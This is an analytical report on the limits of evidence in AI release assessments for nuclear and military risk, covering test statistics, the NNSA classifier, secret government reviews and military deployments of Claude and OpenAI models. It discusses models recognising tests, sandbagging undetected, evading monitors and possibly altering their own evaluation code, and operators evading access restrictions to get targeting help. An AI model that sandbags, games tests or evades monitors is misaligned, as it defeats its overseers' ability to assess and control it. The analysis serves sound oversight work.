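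The counts can also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the card that Anthropic published in May 2026, reports that this model mentioned tests more often than other recent Claude models. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, and Anthropic was confident that the Petri result was wrong. If two methods show changes in opposite directions, neither is precise enough to use for correcting a safety score.

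Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before release and observed little misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often identified the situation as a test. By September, Apollo had concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the model's card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

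In one test, OpenAI planted a second "flag" (the hidden text that marks success in a hacking exercise) in the software surrounding some difficult problems, to see whether Astra would take it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions the result because of the model's awareness of tests, and cannot rule out that Astra was faking good behaviour. That is a weak finding, because a well-behaved model and a model that recognises traps would both pass, so the test doesn't favour the paper's view over OpenAI's.

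For nuclear or military uses, sandbagging is the greater worry, because a model that hid its knowledge would make an inability argument look stronger than it was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected. The findings about evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to. Testers can sometimes overcome sandbagging by training the model on correct answers, which makes it harder for the model to withhold what it knows, but this requires people who can write those answers. Security researchers can write them for known software flaws, but few people outside classified laboratories could write them for weapon design.

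### Test conditions and deadlines

Testers can also be wrong about their own experiment. On 22 September, nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations that it had misconfigured. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 card after finding that the model had reached some answers in a web-search test by routes the testers had not intended. The correction lowered the best single-agent score only from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. In a multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic flagged 11 such answers and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still got eight of them right.

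These corrections barely changed the results, but similar errors could matter a great deal. If a filter stayed on after testers thought they had removed it, a capable model would look incapable. If a test computer has a connection that nobody knows about, the model may act on the outside world and cause harm during the test. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after the Hugging Face break-in exposed weaknesses in them.

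Deadlines make such errors more likely. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could in principle have altered the tests meant to expose them. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. That reason is somewhat circular, since the model had helped to run the evaluation process that looked for the evidence. Anthropic's other reason, that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous aims, does not depend on those tests. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand, which could spoil a result even if the model had no aims.

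### What a clean record supports

Testers often report that a safeguard stopped every attempt. If a filter has a true failure rate of p and testers send it n independent harmful requests, the chance that it blocks them all is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A low failure rate makes a clean record likely, and a high one makes it unlikely. By convention, the 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

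(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen tests, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the limit for several values of n, where n is the number of tests and none succeeded. Its last column gives the probability that a user making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once if the true rate were at the limit.

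| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

If a model's safeguards fail in none of 300 tests, the result supports only the claim that their failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once, which may be enough to obtain a single piece of dangerous information.

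A developer would need about 30 million tests with no failures to support the one-in-ten-million annual limit in the first section's imaginary safety case, even if each test could somehow represent a whole year of use.

Small differences near 100 per cent matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) in one set of tests, up from 96.23 per cent. Over 100 independent attempts, that improvement reduces the attacker's chance of at least one success from 98 per cent to 19 per cent.

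The formula requires independent tests drawn from the requests the developer cares about. If testers write 30 requests and paraphrase each ten times, they have 300 tests but perhaps little more information than 30 tests would give, so the limit may be closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. If they repair the filter after a failure and rerun the same requests without another failure, the result mostly shows that the repair worked on those requests.

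Real attackers do not choose requests at random either. They adapt after each refusal and share methods that work. Once someone finds a reliable method, the failure rate may rise from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for everyone who uses it. Assuming that attempts are independent can also exaggerate the danger, because a user who repeats one bad idea 100 times may be hardly more likely to succeed than a user who tries it once. The 63 per cent figure therefore illustrates how persistence can increase the risk, but it should not be used as a forecast.

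OpenAI's tests of Astra handled this better than a simple average would. Automated attackers adapted over several messages, and the model passed at a budget of n attempts only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. Some attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. The tests covered the model without its production filters, so they directly measure only one layer of protection. They also can't cover a method that no automated attacker has learned to use, so a developer that cites them should limit its claim to attackers of the kind it simulated. The developer should qualify a clean record for a filter that detects nuclear requests in the same way.

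### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

Trials with people come closer to real use than question sets, but their results are easy to misread. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus versions of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

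The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI gave novices no help.

But a difference of one person cannot support that. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and far fewer people finished than they expected. They calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would have detected a doubling of the odds of success from access to the models only about 36 per cent of the time.

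Hong and colleagues also pooled all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some positive effect. (The upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence.) People with AI also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more completions, because they chose the pooled analysis after the trial had produced so few successes, and because it concerns a typical task.

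The claims a developer can make from these figures depend on the limit it set beforehand. If it promised to keep uplift below a factor of three, the pooled estimate supports that promise for novices doing this kind of work, but it would not support a limit of two. Reporting only "no significant uplift" would hide this difference, so a developer should publish the interval to let readers compare it with their own limit.

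The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, so practised users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. To rely on it, a developer releasing a model in late 2026 would have to argue that a result for models more than a year older still applies, which would be hard given how much models have improved.

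### How to state a limitation

Most release assessments include a general caveat about their tests, such as "evaluations cannot capture every risk." This caveat is true of every test, so it does not help a reader decide how far to trust a particular one.

STREAM offers a more useful template, though it covers only chemical and biological question sets. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and set 28 criteria in six groups. Among other things, a developer should report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. It should also say how long its staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and what finding would disprove its conclusion. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body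 and publish that body's statement.

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the standard. They counted 23 criteria, and at least one report met each of 16 of them in part or in full. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation and conditions that would falsify the conclusion. The reports came out before the standard, so these gaps reflect the practice of the time, not a refusal to follow it.

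STREAM assesses how an evaluation is reported, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a poor test of a dangerous system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that completing a checklist does not connect a measurement to the claim that depends on it. The paper asks developers to rely on a result only as far as the evidence warrants. Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter rule, under which developers publish and defend their assumptions, outside experts review them, and regulators can stop development if the defence is inadequate. They also think that many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so their rule could halt a great deal of work. Narrowing the claim is less drastic, and it is enough when the remaining claim still covers the users who will have access.

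Under either approach, a limitation should include the assumption, the reason to doubt it, and what happens to the conclusion if the assumption is false. Developers are most likely to omit the last part, but it is the one decision-makers need. The entries for Tern's enrichment test might look like this.

| Assumption | Reason to doubt it | Effect on the conclusion if false |
|---|---|---|
| The questions cover the steps where amateurs get stuck | Two specialists wrote them without access to classified records | The score says nothing about the missing steps, and the developer cannot claim inability |
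| The testers drew out as much as the four engineers could | The testers had 40 hours and the engineers would have six weeks | The claim holds only for people who spend less time than the testers did |
| The model did not hold back because it recognised a test | It mentioned a possible test in nine of its wrong answers | If it knew all nine answers, its score rises from 20 to 35 per cent, still below the limit of 50 |
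| The test computer had no internet access | Nobody checked the network log | The model may have looked up some answers, so its unaided score could be lower and the conclusion stands |

A reviewer should start with the first two entries because they could change the release decision. The third leaves the conclusion unchanged only if the model recognised the test no more often than its output stated, and the developer should add that condition to the entry.

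## Evidence on nuclear-relevant uses

Tern's 60 questions were about enrichment, which is only one of several nuclear risks. A model might also help someone design a nuclear weapon, steal the material for one, or sabotage a nuclear facility so that it releases radiation. A safety case has to assess these risks separately, because a model could be useless for one and helpful for another, and because testing each requires different experts.

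| Question | What stands in an attacker's way | Who could write a realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model help to design a weapon? | Lack of material; government secrecy about design | Government weapons laboratories |
| Does it help to steal nuclear material? | Guards, barriers, secrecy about layouts and transport | Site operators and security agencies |
| Does it help to sabotage a facility? | The same barriers, plus control systems kept off outside networks | Site operators and specialists in cyberattacks |

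Enrichment doesn't fit neatly into any row because it is a way to make weapons-usable material rather than steal it, and mostly states attempt it. A developer that tests for it should list it separately.

### Why developers cannot write a realistic weapons test

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is secret by default until the government decides to release it. The law calls this information Restricted Data.

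Secrecy rules out most of what a realistic test requires. Whoever writes the questions has to know where real weapons projects tend to fail, or the test will measure only textbook physics. The answer key would be a record of what works. Even marking is a problem, because a cleared specialist who tells a company which of its model's answers were right is confirming them to people without clearance. Biology is much less secret, so Anthropic could publish the average score of human virologists and compare its model with them.

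According to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, which gave the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". The executives who approved the release had presumably seen neither the test questions nor the model's answers.

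Secrecy limits the evidence on what a model can do in nuclear-relevant uses. A model trained on public text may still piece together more than any single public document contains, and a developer without clearance would have difficulty recognizing this.

### The Frontier Model Forum's change of question

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes one attempt to work around the problem. The Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, bringing together specialists in AI and nuclear security. They said at the outset that progress would be hard without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information, so the Forum set weapon design aside and studied the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities.

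The nuclear specialists repeatedly said the two worst outcomes were the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a weapon, and sabotage that seriously harms people and the environment, for example through a massive release of radiation.

They and the AI specialists identified three capabilities that could make these outcomes more likely. A model could gather scattered public information about a site, such as its layout, operations and suppliers, and infer weaknesses that no single document reveals. It could help plan an attack by simulating different ways past the site's defences. It could also write convincing messages to deceive staff, or help find an employee willing to assist. The Forum calls this list preliminary.

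Nuclear sites use defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of passing each of three independent layers, the chance of passing all three is one in a thousand. But the layers depend partly on attackers not knowing how a site protects itself. Civilian operators have long been open about safety, and the Forum suggests that this openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and read through them by hand. A model that can combine all these documents might weaken several layers at once, and the chance of passing all three would then be higher than one in a thousand.

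None of the three capabilities is specific to nuclear sites, so developers already have some relevant evidence, such as tests of cyberattack skills that are relevant to sabotage. This evidence is partial because sites disconnect critical control systems from outside networks, and a model that can find flaws in web browsers may still be unable to reach those systems. Poor performance on the cyber tests would also be weak evidence about whether the model could help plan a physical theft.

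The Forum's claim that its change of question "effectively" avoids the problem of classified information seems too optimistic, because it says later in the same update that much of the critical information about site vulnerabilities and threat scenarios is also sensitive or classified, which makes it hard to design tests and set thresholds. The change does allow testers to use substitutes for classified information. They could invent a facility, write realistic public documents about it, and see whether a model finds the weaknesses they planted. The Forum lists tests that need no classified information as future work, and its update reports no results for any model.

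The update also leaves out AI that operators use inside nuclear facilities. The Forum asked only how AI might help malicious people, so it would also miss harm from well-meant uses. For example, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute objects to the US government using AI to speed up the licensing of nuclear facilities, which it thinks will lead to more mistakes. The Forum's question also doesn't cover advice to leaders on nuclear policy, the subject of Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). A developer that cites the Forum's work should mark all such uses "unexamined" unless it has other evidence.

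### Whether scarce material makes a model safe

According to the Forum, the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge. Even if a small group could do nothing with a model's knowledge of weapon design, that knowledge may still matter.

The argument from scarce material has some merit, but it relies on guards and fences that the developer doesn't control, and it depends on whether the model helps with theft. Suppose a group has one chance in 10,000 of stealing enough material and one chance in ten of turning it into a weapon (both numbers are invented). Its overall chance is one in 100,000. If a model doubles only the chance of building the weapon, the overall chance rises to two in 100,000. If it also doubles the chance of theft, the overall chance rises to four in 100,000. So the developer needs evidence that its model gives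 little help with theft before it can use the scarcity of material to play down help with design.

The argument mostly fails for states, because a government with reactors or enrichment plants may already have material or be able to make it. Such a government may then be limited by expertise and engineering time, which a model could supply. The Forum's workshops dealt with theft and sabotage, so they don't support claims about state programmes.

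The Forum also suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be more appropriate than concentrating on what AI models can do. That may well be the better use of money, but it leaves the developer without evidence about its own model.

### Anthropic's work with the NNSA

Only a government can realistically test whether a model can help with weapon design. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

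After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and had already begun running it on conversations with Claude when it announced the classifier in August 2025.

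The red-teaming and the classifier support different arguments. The red-teaming produced evidence about what the model could do, which an inability argument requires, but those results are secret. The classifier is a safeguard, and the public figures measure how well it recognises certain prompts, not what Claude knows about weapons.

When testing the classifier, the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the cycle. In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent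 of its labels were correct.

### What the classifier's figures support

There were more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of benign ones, but the percentages imply it. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If C is the number of concerning prompts and N the total, the misses were 5.2 per cent of C and also 3.8 per cent of N:

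0.052 × C = 0.038 × N, so C ≈ 0.73 × N

With 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and about 81 benign. These counts are inferred from rounded figures, so the real numbers may differ a little. A test with 231 concerning prompts, 12 of them missed, and 85 benign ones would reproduce all three published percentages.

With no errors in 81 benign prompts, the formula for clean records gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3.6 per cent on the false-positive rate. Whether that is low enough depends on how many harmless nuclear conversations people have with Claude. If there were 100,000 of them and ten worrying ones, reviewers would have to find nine or ten real cases among about 3,600 false alarms at the upper limit. A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent is also compatible with the test result, and would produce a manageable ten false alarms.

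The detection rate is also uncertain. If the classifier missed 12 of 231 prompts, its true miss rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be between 3 and 9 per cent.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) highlights overall accuracy, which is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. Even a classifier that flagged every prompt in this test would have been 73 per cent accurate. In real traffic, almost nobody asks about weapons development, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be accurate nearly all the time.

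Someone with a serious weapons project would probably send many messages, giving the classifier many chances to flag one. If it missed 5.2 per cent of them independently, it would miss two in a row only about 0.3 per cent of the time, but the misses would probably not be independent, since a disguise that works once is likely to work again. Anthropic ran the classifier on only a percentage of traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, and did not state the percentage. If it were a quarter, the classifier would catch about 24 per cent of concerning conversations at the detection rate it had in testing.

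The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use, though it had produced none in the test. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used a system that summarises several flagged conversations together, and found that this extra step correctly identified them as harmless. This is useful evidence for combining the tools, though Anthropic gave no rate of false alarms with or without the extra step.

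In another incident, Anthropic red-teamers who did not know the classifier was running triggered it with deliberately concerning prompts. They could not have adjusted their prompts to suit the classifier, but they also were not trying to evade it, so the incident shows little about how well it would detect someone who was. Anthropic did not report how many prompts they sent.

The evidence supports the modest claim that in 2025 the classifier recognised most openly concerning prompts of the kinds the NNSA had described, and wrongly flagged fewer than about 4 per cent of artificial benign ones. This result is useful in a safeguards argument, which would also need tests with disguised requests and figures on coverage and response times.

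### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the project when WIRED reported on it in October 2025. She argued that if the NNSA probed a model that had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, an unalarming result would not show that the probing was thorough, because the model might have had nothing to reveal. She thought a classifier built from an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient for monitoring nuclear risk. Anthropic replied that it builds safeguards before the risks emerge.

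The reply is a good defence of having a classifier, because a company should start work on safeguards before its model becomes dangerous. But the reply does not address whether the list of indicators is complete, which was the more technical half of Khlaaf's objection.

How much that half matters depends on where the list came from. If cleared specialists wrote the indicators from their own knowledge of weapons programmes, the list would be sound even if the red-teaming was inconclusive. But if most of the indicators came from what Claude said in the red-teaming sessions, the list could miss subjects that only later models can help with. Anthropic says the red-teaming "informed" the list, but only the NNSA can say which possibility is closer to the truth.

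Khlaaf's point about training data also has a limit, because a model without secret documents can still reason from public ones. The Forum's specialists worried about this kind of synthesis, although they were discussing sites, not weapons. The absence of secrets from the training data is therefore some evidence that a model lacks a capability, but that evidence weakens as models get better at research.

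### What the 2026 system cards contain

In its Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic judged that its models did not reach its March 2025 threshold for help to state programmes. That threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the tests Anthropic reported in detail were all biological. It ran no specific chemical evaluations of its own and kept the NNSA's findings private. In the passage on nuclear risks, Anthropic did not state whether the NNSA had tested Opus 4.6 or only earlier models.

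By September 2026, the nuclear part of Anthropic's system cards had become harder to find. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear heading in its table of contents, and the weapons thresholds Anthropic applied were chemical and biological. The company's firmest commitments are also tied to those thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a promise that, once models reach them, Anthropic will keep certain protections, including classifiers and access controls, whatever competitors do.

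Yet Anthropic has not dropped nuclear risks from all its policies. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document for its legal duties, it said the framework covered radiological and nuclear threats and set out tiers for evaluating models against them. The September card refers to that framework repeatedly. Anthropic may have assessed Mythos 5.1 against a nuclear tier without reporting it under a separate heading, or it may not have made such an assessment, and one sentence in the card would be enough to clarify which.

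OpenAI has a different relationship with the nuclear laboratories. It is deploying models to people who already have the expertise, which readers could easily mistake for a safety test. In January 2025, the company announced that about 15,000 scientists at US national laboratories would get access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Some of the work concerns reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and OpenAI staff with security clearance were to review proposed uses. The deployment might eventually produce good evidence about how much a model speeds up a state's physicists, but the announcement contained none.

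### How to report a secret result

Governments are likely to produce more secret results. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give the center versions with weaker safeguards.

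None of this guarantees that readers will learn anything. Under an executive order from June 2026, developers may give the US government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework for those reviews is confidential and that neither side has to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive". His remark identifies the model and the reviewer, but not what the review examined or concluded.

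When nobody releases an agreed statement, other accounts take its place. A US senator told a hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An anonymous official later said, in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic and the National Security Agency declined to comment. That test was about cybersecurity, but a leaked nuclear result could be just as confusing and would be harder to correct publicly.

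A developer can avoid much of this by stating six facts that need not reveal secrets. The table compares these facts with what Anthropic has made public about the NNSA's tests.

| Fact | Public information on the NNSA's tests of Claude |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The NNSA |
| Which version they tested | Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024; the nuclear passage of the Opus 4.6 card names none |
| When | The card dates the partnership from February 2024, Anthropic's 2025 announcement from April |
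| Which question they asked | "Nuclear and radiological risks", with no split between design, theft and sabotage |
| What conclusion they cleared for release | None |
| What they did not test | Not stated |

A full statement for Tern, the invented model, might read: "A national laboratory tested Tern 3.0 for four weeks in March, with its filters off, to see whether the model would help people without nuclear experience design an enrichment plant. The laboratory concluded that the model helped too little to be a reason against public hosted access. It did not examine weapon design, theft, sabotage or help to a state programme, and it has not tested any later version."

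The conclusion should be worded precisely. If the laboratory had said only that it "raised no objection", readers could not tell whether it found the model incapable or found it capable and trusted the filters. The statement should also attribute the conclusion to the laboratory, because a developer that has seen only high-level metrics cannot honestly write "we determined".

A government cannot safely publish an unfavourable verdict, because this would reveal which model is useful to a weapons programme. But if laboratories clear only favourable verdicts for publication, a developer can publish those and stay quiet about the rest, and readers will not know how to interpret the silence. The developer and the laboratory could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short list of permitted statements before the test begins. The list should include a statement that the laboratory reached a conclusion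 it cannot release. Readers would then know not to count the test as support, and reviewers with security clearance would know which test to look into.

The statement also needs an expiry condition, because the developer does not control whether the testing continues. During a dispute in February 2026 over military use of Claude, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the company's technology in response. The order may not have stopped the nuclear evaluations, but if it did, readers of a card that mentioned only a continuing partnership could not tell that the newest model had not been evaluated.

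## Evidence on military uses

The dispute behind that order was about what the US armed forces could do with Claude. Most of the tests described so far concern people a developer wants to stop, such as amateurs planning to make a pathogen or thieves at a nuclear site. An army, by contrast, is a customer with permission to use the model. It may receive the model on special terms, and it can cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

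### Why misuse tests say little about armies

What a low score implies for safety depends on whether the use is permitted. If a model is bad at identifying vehicles in satellite images, this supports an inability argument about terrorists, who would gain little from the model. But if an army is permitted to rely on the model, the same score is worrying because officers may act on its mistakes.

Safeguards can also vary by contract. A developer may relax filters that would block discussion of weapons, and its staff may not see conversations on a classified network, though they would review them on the public service. The argument about safeguards made for the public version then no longer applies.

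Misuse tests cover harm from users with bad intentions. Military harm can also come from a model's mistake, such as listing a hospital as a barracks, or from advice that pushes a crisis towards war. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests doesn't detect either problem.

### What evidence each use needs

"Military use" covers tasks with very different risks. Nuclear command and control, the last row below, means the sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to learn of an attack and order a nuclear strike.

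| Use | How harm could arise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | The model invents a fact or misses one, and analysts believe it | Error rates on realistic material, including material an enemy has faked; how often analysts catch the errors |
| Planning | The model overlooks a constraint or steers staff towards a narrow set of options | Trials in which staffs plan the same operation with and without it |
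| Target recommendation | The model marks civilians or a protected site | False-positive rates where most candidates are civilian; how often reviewers reject wrong targets at wartime pace |
| Autonomous weapons | The weapon selects and attacks the wrong target with no further human decision | Tests of the whole weapon in realistic conditions, including jamming, and of the means to stop it |
| Nuclear command and control | A false warning or escalatory advice reaches leaders who have minutes to decide | Tests of the whole warning and decision process, and of the advice under many framings and deadlines |

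A model's accuracy is only part of the evidence on target recommendation. Suppose analysts run a model over 1,000 buildings, 20 of which have a military use, and it classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 19 military buildings and 49 civilian ones as military, so only 28 per cent of its flags are right. If reviewers catch four in five of the false flags, about ten civilian buildings remain flagged. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share when they have hundreds of flags to check. A developer can measure the model's accuracy, but the reviewers' performance depends on the army's staff and procedures.

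Testing helps least with nuclear command and control. Real warnings of nuclear attack are too rare for anyone to measure a model's error rate on them, and simulations don't reproduce the fear and confusion of a real warning.

An analyst can also move through the first three uses without changing software. They might ask for a summary of reports about a town, then a list of military sites in it, then a ranking of those sites. By the third request the model is recommending targets, and evidence about its summaries does not cover that.

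### Frontier models in service in 2026

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations in the war with Iran, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). It did so hours after Trump's order. Analysts probably accessed Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose platforms combine streams of intelligence and let users query a language model.

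The order followed months of argument over permitted uses. The defence department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* recounts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage.

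According to Arab News' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*, Anthropic says AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of rights. The Pentagon says private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Tests could support or undermine Anthropic's claim about reliability, but they could not settle whether companies should have that power, so the two sides might still disagree about the contract even if they agreed on the results.

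On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation illegal. Anthropic had a second lawsuit pending in Washington over a separate designation. On 25 September, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company from military contracts.

Lin's findings bear on safety only indirectly. She wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. This compares Claude with its rivals but does not establish that any of them is fit for a particular task. She also rejected the government's claim that Anthropic could keep backdoor access to models in national security systems. That finding helped Anthropic in court, but it complicates a safeguards argument, because a developer that cannot reach a deployed model may also be unable to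 monitor its use or repair a filter.

On 27 February, OpenAI reached a deal with the Department of War for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI keeps some control over the model by supplying it only through the cloud, running its own filters, and keeping engineers and safety researchers with security clearance involved. It says it will not provide models without safety training. On 2 March it added contract language against the deliberate surveillance of US persons, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

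The published contract's restriction on weapons is narrower than the red line. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control, that clause does not forbid the use.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model to run on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only service rules out. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after jamming cuts its link, but less convincing for a weapon with a stable connection. Cloud-only deployment also offers no protection against bad target recommendations, which a person could read from the cloud and act on.

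The company also says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. Its announcement doesn't say how many violations the classifiers detect or how many legitimate requests they block. The Justice Department had argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations, and a classifier that wrongly blocks an urgent request could cause a similar problem.

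The announcement also does not name a model version, a system card or a test result, so a reader cannot match what the department received to a published release assessment. The name "Claude" in accounts of the Iran war does not identify a specific Anthropic model either, because it covers many models. Even a system card for the same weights would cover only part of a military deployment, because the classified service may run different filters and the model would work with secret data and military software that the public tests did not include.

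### Hostile forces and the public version

Armed forces can also use a model without a contract. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who attacked military intelligence targets in Ukrainian and European governments. In the report's most direct example of targeting help, quoted in Mint's *US-Iran war*, Anthropic found that an Iran-linked account had used Claude to develop "targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region".

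With Claude's help, the operators built a Python program that compiled "targeting handbooks" from public information. The material included names of US personnel taken from photograph captions, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The operators also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in the kinds of satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial controls that ships carry.

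Anthropic does not offer its services in Iran. According to The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral*, operators evaded this restriction with VPNs and foreign phone numbers and servers. Ceder (2026) reported in *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* that Anthropic banned the account, added safeguards and informed government agencies. He also described a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop targeting software for guided missiles.

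The Iranian case shows that people attempt this use and that the safeguards did not stop it in time. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because every source was public and a trained intelligence staff could have compiled the same handbook, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic's report does not indicate whether the work contributed to an attack. Estimating uplift would require comparing analysts doing this job with and without the model, as in the biology trials.

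Banning the account may also have come too late to undo the help. Unless the program sends requests to Claude each time it runs, it will keep collecting data after its developers lose access.

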